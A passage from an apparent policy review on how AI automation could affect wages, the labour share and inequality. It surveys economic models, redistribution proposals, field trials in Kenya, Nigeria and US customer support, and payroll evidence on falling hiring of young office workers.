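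In one model, with the parameter values used, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take on 9% of the tasks still done by people each year. If the rate is above 18% a year, wages eventually collapse and stay low. Someone who wants higher wages therefore has reason to welcome automation up to a certain speed and resist it beyond that.

Korinek and Suh calculate how much output an economy would lose if its government held automation to the best speed for wages. In their baseline AGI scenario, the government would do nothing for 14 years and then start to hold automation back. Wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually give up almost 100% of the output it could have had. By contrast, once output had grown tenfold, a transfer of about 4% of it would return workers' incomes to their starting level.

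### Why total wages might still rise

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about total wages, even though he expects the labour share to fall to zero. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which an economy doesn't need in order to grow. Once AI can do any job and computing power keeps expanding, machines take on all the bottleneck work. A worker is then worth the computing power it would take to do his work, and no employer will pay more than that. The world's computers already have at least a thousand times the estimated capacity of a single human brain, and that capacity could grow enormously, so wages become a tiny part of total income.

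Yet in Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. A typical group of workers could move to a zone without AI, work as people did before it, and produce output worth their old wages. If competitive markets keep them in the AI economy instead, their work must be worth at least as much there.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse because workers start out with machines. Full automation makes those machines about three times as expensive to rent, since they can now do any job. Equipping the AI-free zone as before would then cost more than its entire output. Restrepo acknowledges the difficulty. He notes that his proof assumes workers and computing power are the only scarce resources, and that people in a zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for anything else they needed, such as land. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land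 and energy, and that people also own the land, though this ownership would do little for those who rent.

His result also covers workers as a group. If computing power limits automation, each job disappears gradually and people have time to move to other work. If AI's abilities are the limit, a job can vanish as soon as a program can do it. Some evidence favours the gradual case. In a June 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that a leading AI chip, the H100, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, which suggests that computing power is scarce.

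### When income comes from ownership

If most income goes to owners, the distribution of gains depends on who those owners are. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) examines the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it. They think he was wrong about the past, because equipment needed workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich saved more, returns on capital therefore fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove this check on the concentration of wealth.

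Income and wealth in the United States are already very unequal. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. The figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Many poorer families' main asset is a home, which would gain little from automation. The fastest-growing AI companies are often private, so small investors can't buy into them directly.

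The outlook is worse for poor countries. They have been catching up because imported machines made their cheap labour more productive. If labour no longer matters, Trammell and Patel expect that process to slow or end, and each country's income to be roughly proportional to the capital it started with. A dividend for Americans would do nothing for a garment worker in Bangladesh, who is closer to the world's worst-off than an unemployed American accountant.

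They propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects to both the forecast and the tax. He argues that the labour share can reach zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps earning enough to be worth accumulating forever. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% on top, every new machine must return more than 33% a year, however many already exist.

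Albrecht is probably right that a labour share of zero is an extreme case, but this matters little to the dispute about protection, because he accepts that owners' share might reach 70% or 80%. In the opening example, a labour share of 25% was enough to make workers poorer.

His objection to the tax is stronger. Savers who insist on a certain return after tax will save less until they get it. Companies then have fewer machines, workers produce less, and wages fall. An international agreement can stop capital from moving abroad, but it can't prevent this drop in saving. The problem is serious while machines still raise wages, but it largely disappears in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where wages no longer depend on the number of machines. There, the tax would lower growth instead. Trammell and Patel accept that loss of growth. They later added that a flat tax on consumption, with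 the revenue divided equally, would avoid it in a simple version of such an economy, but wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating.

Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* identifies a more basic assumption, that the world will continue to support human life. Owning shares in an AI company would not benefit people if the company's systems killed them.

### Cheaper goods and new work

Many economists doubt that workers need rescuing. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), published a few days after the payments company Block announced cuts from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000, challenges the assumption that fewer of today's jobs must mean poorer workers. Lower prices are one way workers could gain. If AI makes legal advice, tutoring and medical diagnosis nearly free, workers might live better on lower pay. But the 50 in the opening example is already adjusted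 for average prices, so falling prices help workers further only if the things they buy get cheaper faster than average, and rent may not fall that fast.

Workers could also receive some of the gains through new kinds of work. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind whom Patel interviewed alongside Trammell, argues that human work could keep its value if customers will pay extra for it, for example to have a doctor deliver a diagnosis when software did the rest. In one of his experiments, buyers offered much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. When the print was one of 500, offers for the human version dropped sharply, while offers for the AI version didn't change. Buyers seemed to be paying for a connection with the artist.

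Trammell replied that a Mongolian in the distant past might have expected people to get their fill of yogurt and horses and then spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Korinek and Suh raise the further difficulty that new jobs tend to combine old abilities in new ways. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new occupation, but it consists of reading, writing and judging results, so a machine that can do those things can do the job.

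Imas doesn't claim to know which way it will go, because nobody has good data on how much people would pay to keep a person involved. He is more confident that the economy won't shrink when laid-off workers stop spending, since that would happen only if the owners of AI neither spent nor invested their extra income. But maintaining total output wouldn't by itself help the laid-off workers.

### What protection costs in growth

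*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) shows how protecting workers could correct a mistake in companies' decisions to automate. Supporters of speed often assume that such protection must make a country poorer. Displaced workers take time to find new occupations and can't borrow much in the meantime. Suppose automating a clerk's job means giving up $100 of income now for $110 next year. A company that can borrow at 5% will do it. A clerk who is behind on his rent would not accept that trade, but he bears much of the early loss and the company has no reason to consider his situation.

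Beraja and Zorzi conclude that too much automation happens too soon, and that a government should slow it even if it cares only about efficiency and not about redistribution. In the 2022 version of their work, the best policy lengthened the half-life of the transition from 20 years to 47 and raised welfare by about 4%. The tax on automation used to achieve this should fall to zero in the long run.

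This result holds only if the government cannot fully support displaced workers by other means. If it could pay the clerk's rent while he retrained, the case for slowing automation would weaken. Cutting unemployment insurance therefore strengthens the case for a tax on automation, which gives anyone who wants fast AI a reason to support generous benefits.

Other work suggests that the right tax is small. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning asked how heavily to tax a technology that widens inequality when the government can already tax high incomes. They estimated that the best tax on industrial robots is between 1% and 3.7%, and found that it may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. These estimates are based on robots that had modest effects on wages, so they may not hold for machines that can do most jobs. They are still evidence against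 assuming that a fair tax must be very high.

An AI company could also protect workers through its prices. Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo considered this in *The Price of Intelligence* (2025), a paper for the International Monetary Fund. A company that valued everyone's welfare would charge less than the most profitable price, because wider use brings gains that outweigh the harm to displaced workers. One that mainly wanted to avoid disrupting the labour market would at first charge more, especially if its product threatened low-paid jobs. So a company that promises to benefit humanity still has to decide whether to put customers or displaced workers first.

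### Compensation in principle and in fact

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests of whether a change is an improvement. On Kaldor's version, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. The winners don't have to pay. The opening example passes easily with or without the transfer of 10, but the worker whose pay fell is compensated only if the transfer is made.

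In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total pay is stable, but restoring white-collar workers' total pay to what it would have been without AI would cost about 9% of GDP. They say no country has ever compensated people for technological change on that scale. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks this overstates the difficulty because, over ten years, many accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead. Governments can also move taxes from wages to consumption. If workers receive 45% of income and do about 45% of the spending, each dollar moved saves them 55 cents, so moving taxes worth 5% of GDP would save them 2.75% of GDP.

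That is less than a third of the 9%, and it would go to the wrong people. A nurse whose pay had risen would get a tax cut, while an unemployed accountant with no wages to tax would gain nothing from the cut and would pay higher prices. Tabarrok grants that the unemployed would still need payments.

He also cites precedents for large compensation. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and after abolishing slavery Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP in a single settlement. The British case shows that a government can raise the money, but none of it went to the people who had been enslaved.

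Sometimes a company gains too little from automation to cover what the worker loses. Suppose a company replaces a clerk earning $60,000 with software that costs $57,000 in chips and electricity, and the clerk finds another job at $45,000. The company gains $3,000 and the clerk loses $15,000. Patel asked whether many jobs could disappear this way, leaving too little new wealth to compensate people. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely, because technology able to replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow quickly. If so, slow or mediocre AI could be harder on the workers it replaces than very good AI, which is a point in favour of progress.

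Even then, a government has to work out who lost a job because of AI, and voters have to accept the payments. Patel gave the example of a Meta worker who had earned $200,000 a year. Few people on half that income would vote to replace his salary. Imas worries most about people gradually moving into worse-paid jobs, because governments may not respond to a slow decline in pay as they do to a sudden jump in unemployment.

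### Growing first and sharing later

A country could let AI grow now and redistribute the gains later, when there is more to share. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) notes that extreme growth would bring in a lot of tax revenue, which could support people whom AI had hurt. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution could become easier once machines do the work, because the government would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage effort. Voters may also be more willing to tax an inherited fortune than a surgeon's salary.

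But the people who would have to pay may become harder to tax. If investors respond to a tax by putting all their new money in a low-tax country abroad, that country eventually has twice as much capital as the high-tax one. This takes around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and one year if it earns 100%. Robot factories also need no local workforce, so they can be built almost anywhere. A country that attracts most of them might become too powerful for others to pressure.

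Workers also stand to lose bargaining power. They can strike now because employers need them. Trammell and Patel discuss the theory that democracy spread because workers had this power, and that it could fade once owners no longer need workers and robotic armies can put down revolts. They think societies could deliberately keep power widely shared, as people took up exercise when their jobs stopped keeping them fit. Even if they are right, that is a reason to create the institutions for this early, while workers can still insist on them.

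The form of sharing matters for the same reason. Imas fears that people who depend on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever held office, whereas people who own shares have property rights. But a public fund that buys shares has to choose which ones, and today's leading AI company may be worthless in ten years. Trammell suggested a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, to buy shares for everyone. Buying early would also make the gains easier to share. A fund that owned 5% of the winning companies before their value rose a hundredfold would receive its share of the gain automatically, while a legislature that waited would have to pass a tax against the wishes of the people who had just become richest.

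### Proposals and what would trigger them

Since nobody knows how large the gains will be, several proposals take effect only if AI changes the economy enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would respond to 10% unemployment with more generous unemployment insurance, help for particular industries and relief for basic needs. For unprecedented unemployment, it suggests new taxes to pay for a basic income, public investment funds or shares for citizens. Anthropic has also listed taxes on automation among ideas for a middle case with measurable job losses and falling wages. Anthropic, which itself sells AI, writes that the main challenge has shifted from stimulating growth to "making sure the gains are widely shared".

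Support that starts only when unemployment rises would never start in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages collapse while everyone still has a job. It would also miss a clerk who moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one. A trigger based on wages and the labour share as well as unemployment would cover both cases.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a set share of the world's output. A company that never earned that much would owe nothing, and companies might agree more readily while none of them knows which will earn that much. The promise would be hard to enforce, because it would fall due when the company was at its most powerful.

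A tax on AI use would bring in money sooner, but not much at first. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government. On revenue of $200 billion, that would be $6 billion, or about $18 for each American. That could start a fund, but providing 9% of GDP would take hundreds of times as much.

In *AI for All Americans*, Reid Hoffman (2026), an investor who co-founded LinkedIn, writes that the case for maximum speed offers little to a worker who loses a job in 2027. He wants towns to negotiate in public over data centres and to reject deals that give a company a thirty-year tax break and leave residents to pay for its power lines. The benefits of such negotiations would reach people sooner than those of a national fund, but only people who live where a company wants to build. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) compares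 three views, in which AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones, and argues that governments should start to act before they know which is right.

### Acemoglu and Gans on who decides

All these proposals divide the gains from whatever AI companies choose to build. Daron Acemoglu thinks the public should also have a say in that choice. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects a series of questions about AI that Acemoglu posted in October 2026, along with replies by the economist Joshua Gans. When people say that an AI system should follow human goals, Acemoglu asks whose goals they mean, since AI executives' interests differ from those of American workers and people in developing countries.

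Gans agrees with Acemoglu that someone always chooses the goals and that the public may not notice the resulting biases, but they disagree about the remedy. By Gans's account, Acemoglu would confine AI to safe uses, treating it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that this would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. Under such a rule, he says, most people would never have used AI. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with flawed people. He admits he is biased, because the rule would probably have forbidden his own start-up.

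Gans's objection is persuasive for a tutoring program, because a teacher can correct its mistakes. It is weaker for irreversible harms, and it doesn't apply to a dividend, which doesn't forbid any experiments. Someone could agree with him that people should be free to try AI widely and still want a public fund to own part of the companies that make it.

Acemoglu's second question is why experts should direct a technology that will supposedly change every part of life. The usual answers, he writes, are that politics is too polarised, AI is too complicated for most voters, competition will restrain AI companies, and the companies' leaders are ethical enough to trust. He finds much of this unconvincing and thinks that large challenges sometimes bring divided societies together. The disagreement also matters for sharing the gains later, because Gans's approach of fixing problems as they appear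 works for lost wages only if the people who lost them can still win a vote on the remedy.

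## Trials and labour data: who has gained and who has lost so far

Nobody can restore lost wages without knowing who has lost them. Trials have mostly found that AI makes workers more productive. US payroll records show no general loss of jobs up to mid-2026, but companies have been hiring far fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI can do.

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company while it introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, which ran on an early model from OpenAI's GPT family, read each chat and suggested replies that the agents could edit or ignore. Because some agents got it before others, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. A faulty product or a weak economy would have affected both groups. The comparison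 is less reliable than if agents had been chosen at random, since managers might have started with those they expected to do well.

Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced resolved about 30% more, and an agent with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as one without it who had been there for over six months. The best agents hardly gained, as they worked slightly faster but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

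Some of the improvement came from learning. When the software broke down and offered no suggestions, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before it was introduced. Customers were also politer to agents who had the software, and fewer new agents quit.

The assistant probably helped beginners by passing on what the best agents did. Those agents were in effect training their colleagues, and the researchers ask whether companies should pay workers for such data. The study had no wage data, so it can't show whether agents earned any more as a result.

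Earlier experiments with writers, programmers, law students and consultants also found that AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong performers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the routines of the best customer-service agents. So within a single workplace, AI has tended to help the people furthest behind. But much other work differs from customer support, where agents mostly need good answers to questions that somebody has answered before.

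### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI on the much broader task of running a business. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements. A random half got an adviser that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to answer questions over WhatsApp, and the other half got ordinary business guides. Only one of the 640 owners later mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before. Interest rates, power cuts and other business conditions in Kenya affected both halves alike.

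On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But in the published version of the study, businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices and buying advertising, which lose money if they don't attract enough customers. The stronger owners chose suggestions that fitted their own business, such as finding other sources of power during blackouts or introducing a detergent that car-wash customers wanted.

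These figures come from a few hundred people whose incomes vary a lot from month to month, so the 10% and the 15% are both imprecise. The difference between the two groups is more reliable, partly because the researchers had announced in advance that they would look for it. GPT-4 is also an old model. A current one might give better advice, but that wouldn't be enough if struggling owners still chose the wrong parts of it.

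If struggling owners count as the most disadvantaged users, the adviser fails Gabriel's minimum standard because it left them worse off. A company that tested the adviser before release and checked only the average result would have missed this harm. To find it, the company would have had to break down the results by how well each business was doing at the start, which takes very little extra time once the trial is running.

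### Clinics and classrooms

Medical trials bear most directly on the claim that delaying AI causes deaths. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. It compares clinicians who had an AI tool that checked their notes and flagged likely mistakes with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

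That is a large improvement for patients who seldom see a specialist. But patients did not report feeling significantly better afterwards, and the study was not designed to count deaths. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped carry out the research. The clinics had to coach their staff to act on the warnings, so the benefit came from careful introduction as well as the software. Clinicians made every decision, so this is a poor example of a benefit that requires dropping precautions.

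*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the World Bank in Nigeria. For six weeks, secondary-school students practised English after school with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot based on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about 9% of their classmates. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time on English.

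The programme helped students at every level, but those who started ahead gained more than those who started behind, and girls gained more than boys. Someone who cares only about how the weakest students fare should welcome it, though concern about the gap between strong and weak students would be a reason to redesign it.

Whether AI favoured people who started behind varied across the trials. It did in customer support, where beginners could use its suggestions almost unchanged. In Kenya it probably hurt those who started behind, because they had to judge its advice for themselves. In Nigeria it helped them, but less than it helped others.

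### Fewer jobs for beginners

None of these trials measures what happens to people who never get the job, so researchers use payroll records for that. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks.

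Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%. So AI had not caused general job losses.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

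Few of these young people had lost a job. Workers of all ages were leaving or losing jobs less often than before. The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people for exposed work. Pay hardly changed, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses or shares.

The decline was also steepest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for workers over 40, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the task themselves. The researchers suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes knowledge gained from experience more valuable.

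### Separating AI from interest rates and other causes

A lot else changed around the time ChatGPT appeared. American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, technology companies were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, and some economists think remote work makes employers less willing to hire juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared occupations that were alike in these respects. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

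| Occupations compared are alike in | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no adjustment) | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Scope for remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause. Leaving out technology firms and computing jobs also makes little difference to the gap.

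Education is much harder to dismiss. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether this weakens the case that AI caused the gap depends on why education matters. The smaller figure is closer to AI's effect if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. But if they are struggling because AI can do what they learned at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better. The researchers treat the two figures as a range.

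Some evidence favours the smaller figure. A Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, summarised by the education group All4Ed (2026), found that young graduates had been taking longer to find work for decades, well before the pandemic or AI. But a slow decline over decades wouldn't explain why young workers did so much worse after 2022 specifically in jobs where people use AI as a substitute. Occupations with few graduates also showed a gap between work more and less exposed to AI, where it extended to workers as old as 30.

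Employment in occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later fall only reversed that boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, fell about 30 percentage points from its 2020 peak. Roughly 13 of those points had brought it back to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the remaining 17 took it below that level.

A bigger reason for caution is that national figures show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. ADP's customers tend to be large firms, so some young people may have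 found work at smaller ones that the records don't cover. The data don't establish that AI has removed 19% of young Americans' office jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

Two newer studies use government records. Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, also found less hiring of young people in AI-exposed industries, and found that interest rates explained little of the decline. Hyman and colleagues (2026) used unemployment claims in California and found tentative signs that exposed workers with degrees were losing jobs more often. If that holds up, AI's effects may be spreading from people looking for their first job to people who already have one.

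### Denmark's records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check which workers and employers had taken up AI, which the American researchers couldn't. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danes at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours up to December 2024.

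People who used chatbots earned between 4% and 9% more than similar people who didn't, but this gap existed before ChatGPT. After allowing for that, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day. Because the researchers compared people in the same occupation at the same time, a rise in interest rates would have affected users and non-users alike.

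About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. Chatbot users who moved to a new occupation tended to move to a better-paid one, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. There were too few of them to raise average earnings, and people who change jobs successfully may be unusual in other ways.

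These results are awkward for both sides of the argument about safeguards. After two years, people who were saving an hour a day earned no more for it, which counts against the claim that AI's gains reach workers on their own. But office workers' pay and hours hadn't fallen either, so the results also count against the claim that AI was already making them poorer.

In the Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in jobs for beginners in several occupations, including software development and customer support, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots. Early-career workers' share of employment in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. They calculated that employers' use of chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that, or less than a quarter.

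The American and Danish studies therefore both find that young people are getting fewer of these jobs, but why is still an open question. The Danish data end in December 2024, before companies had AI that could work on long tasks by itself. This timing can't be the whole explanation, because the American gap was already large by then.

Each method has a weakness. Comparing occupations can confuse the effects of AI with those of anything else that affects the same occupations, such as a weak market for graduates. Comparing employers can miss effects on employers who don't use AI. For example, an accountancy firm that expects software to do a trainee's work within two years may stop hiring trainees now, even if nobody there uses AI yet. If many firms do this, AI causes a decline in hiring that doesn't show up as a difference between firms with and without it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention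 hiring freezes of this kind as a possible explanation, along with the state of the wider economy.

The ADP records can't establish whether AI caused the decline, because the firms are anonymous and nobody can tell which ones use AI. The decline among young people in the most exposed jobs was about 19% in the states where people use Anthropic's model Claude most, and smallest in the states where they use it least. That is consistent with an effect of AI, but the states that use AI most may well differ from the rest in other ways.

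### Office jobs that never appeared

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report on American white-collar work as a whole by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. If white-collar employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend, there would have been about 33.4 million such jobs. There were 31.9 million, about 1.5 million fewer.

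About 700,000 of the missing jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The other 800,000 are jobs that the old trend predicted but that were never added. Like the payroll study, the report attributes the shortfall more to reduced hiring than to layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but had barely changed across the wider economy.

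The 1.5 million is the weakest of these figures as evidence about AI, because it comes from extending a trend line. This method can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of high interest rates or of companies cutting staff they hired during the pandemic, both of which the report says may have contributed. Starting the line in a different year would also change the figure. The job advertisement figures are more informative because they compare industries that use AI heavily with the rest of the economy.

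### How a helpful tool can reduce hiring

In trials, AI helps beginners most, yet companies are hiring fewer of them. A hypothetical support centre shows how both can happen. It has 100 agents, who together resolve 1,000 problems an hour, and 30 of them leave each year. AI then raises everyone's output by 15%, so 87 agents can handle the same number of problems. The company dismisses nobody, but in the first year it hires 17 people instead of 30.

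If agents also like their work more, as they seemed to in the customer-support study, perhaps only 25 leave, and the company needs just 12 recruits. It employs 13% fewer people but hires 60% fewer. A trial at this centre would correctly show that productivity had risen, that beginners had gained most and that fewer people wanted to quit, but it would leave out the 18 people who would otherwise have been hired.

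The effect on jobs depends on how much work there is. If better service brought in 15% more customers with problems, the company would still need all 100 agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that their data couldn't show whether the company would hire more beginners because they had become more useful, or replace agents with a better AI system.

Most help for displaced workers is designed for people who had a job to lose. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of past wages, so a graduate whom no company has hired usually gets nothing. Raising the payments wouldn't help her, but creating jobs could. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, instead of relying on cash payments.

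However, a graduate without an office job is not usually among the worst-off. Federal Reserve figures for March 2026, cited in University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree*, put unemployment at 5.6% for recent graduates and 4.2% for all workers. Those graduates are doing worse than graduates used to, but most still have better prospects than someone who left school at 16. Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists a September 2026 Wall Street Journal story about Americans without degrees enjoying one of their best job markets in years. Someone who applied the difference principle strictly to these data might find little reason yet to slow AI down for the sake of American workers.

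AI may also hurt workers without degrees. Clerks, receptionists and bank tellers mostly have no degree, and AI can do much of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect people in jobs like these less than it protects graduates. Young women have also lost more ground than young men, because more of them work in occupations exposed to AI. Graduates who can't find office work may compete for the jobs that people without degrees now hold.

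### Who can use AI at all

People need access to AI to gain from using it, and access is very unequal. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a 2025 paper by World Bank researchers, estimates from web traffic what share of internet users in each group of countries used ChatGPT. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes the share of people who use the internet. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the share of each group's population that used ChatGPT in 2025.

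| Countries | People who use the internet | Internet users who use ChatGPT | Share of all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 94% | 24% | About 23% |
| Low-income | 23% | 0.7% | About 0.2% |

That is more than one person in five in rich countries and about one in 600 in the poorest. These figures are approximate, because people in poor countries may use other chatbots and use has grown everywhere since. In middle-income countries, around 5% of internet users use ChatGPT, which is much closer to the share in poor countries than in rich ones, though China lowers the figure because ChatGPT isn't officially available there. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a long period in which poorer countries had been catching up.

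Someone without electricity or a data connection is not directly affected when a new model comes out three months earlier or when testing delays it by three months. Cheap connections and phones would help them more, and widening access this way is itself a distributive safeguard. Some of the access gap is easier to close, though. The Kenyan trial used WhatsApp because nearly 90% of Kenyans already had it.

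Access also varies a good deal within rich countries, partly depending on the employer. In the exposed Danish occupations, 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, but only 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and provided training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Workers there also reported the largest benefits. If those benefits ever lead to higher pay, these workers will probably get it first.

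### People whom the studies leave out

Almost none of this research follows the poorest people in the world. The ADP study covers full-time employees, mostly at larger American firms. The Danish study covers office workers and teachers in one of the richest countries. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria took place in poorer countries, but the World Bank classes both as lower-middle-income rather than low-income, and the participants were not the poorest people there. The typical Kenyan business owner in the trial was 26 and had a college degree. The Nigerian students were still in school at an age when many of the poorest have left.

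AI may affect a small farmer in Malawi even if he never uses a chatbot. Better weather forecasts or cheaper medicines could improve his life, but he could also lose money that a relative sends home from a call centre abroad. Companies often place support work in countries with lower wages, so some of the agents an American company no longer needs to hire would have worked in Manila or Nairobi, and American payroll records do not count them.

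For people like these, claims that AI is already helping or hurting the worst-off are guesses. A trial could test such claims by choosing villages at random, giving some of them an AI health or farming adviser that works by voice on a basic phone, and surveying every household for several years, including those that never called it.

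## History: earlier technologies, wages and safety rules

People who argue about AI and the poor often turn to history. Those who favor rapid progress cite the late twentieth century, when growth usually raised the incomes of the poor, while those who favor stronger protections cite the Industrial Revolution, when many British workers waited decades to gain much. The history of safety rules is just as contested. Strict rules delayed some medicines and may have held back nuclear power, but air travel grew enormously under strict rules.

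### Growth and the poorest fifth

The best-known evidence that growth lifts everyone comes from two World Bank economists. Dollar and Kraay (2002), in *Growth Is Good for the Poor*, collected data on incomes from 1950 to 1999 and worked out what the poorest fifth of each country's people received:

income per person in the poorest fifth = their share of total income × average income / 0.2

If the average income is $10,000 and the poorest fifth receive 6% of the total, they average $3,000 each. If the overall average doubles and their share stays at 6%, they average $6,000. If their share falls to 3%, they still average $3,000 despite the growth.

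Dollar and Kraay compared 285 periods of at least five years in 92 countries. When average income grew by 1%, the income of the poorest fifth grew by about 1.19%, and in most of their tests they couldn't distinguish this from 1%. So the poorest fifth's share of income didn't tend to rise or fall as countries got richer. This was true in every region, and whether growth was fast or slow.

Dollar and Kraay also looked for policies that raised the share of income going to the poor. They found no systematic effect from primary schooling, democracy, or public spending on health and education, and weak evidence that smaller governments raised the share. But they warned that errors in the survey data could be hiding real effects, and that growth was not all the poor needed.

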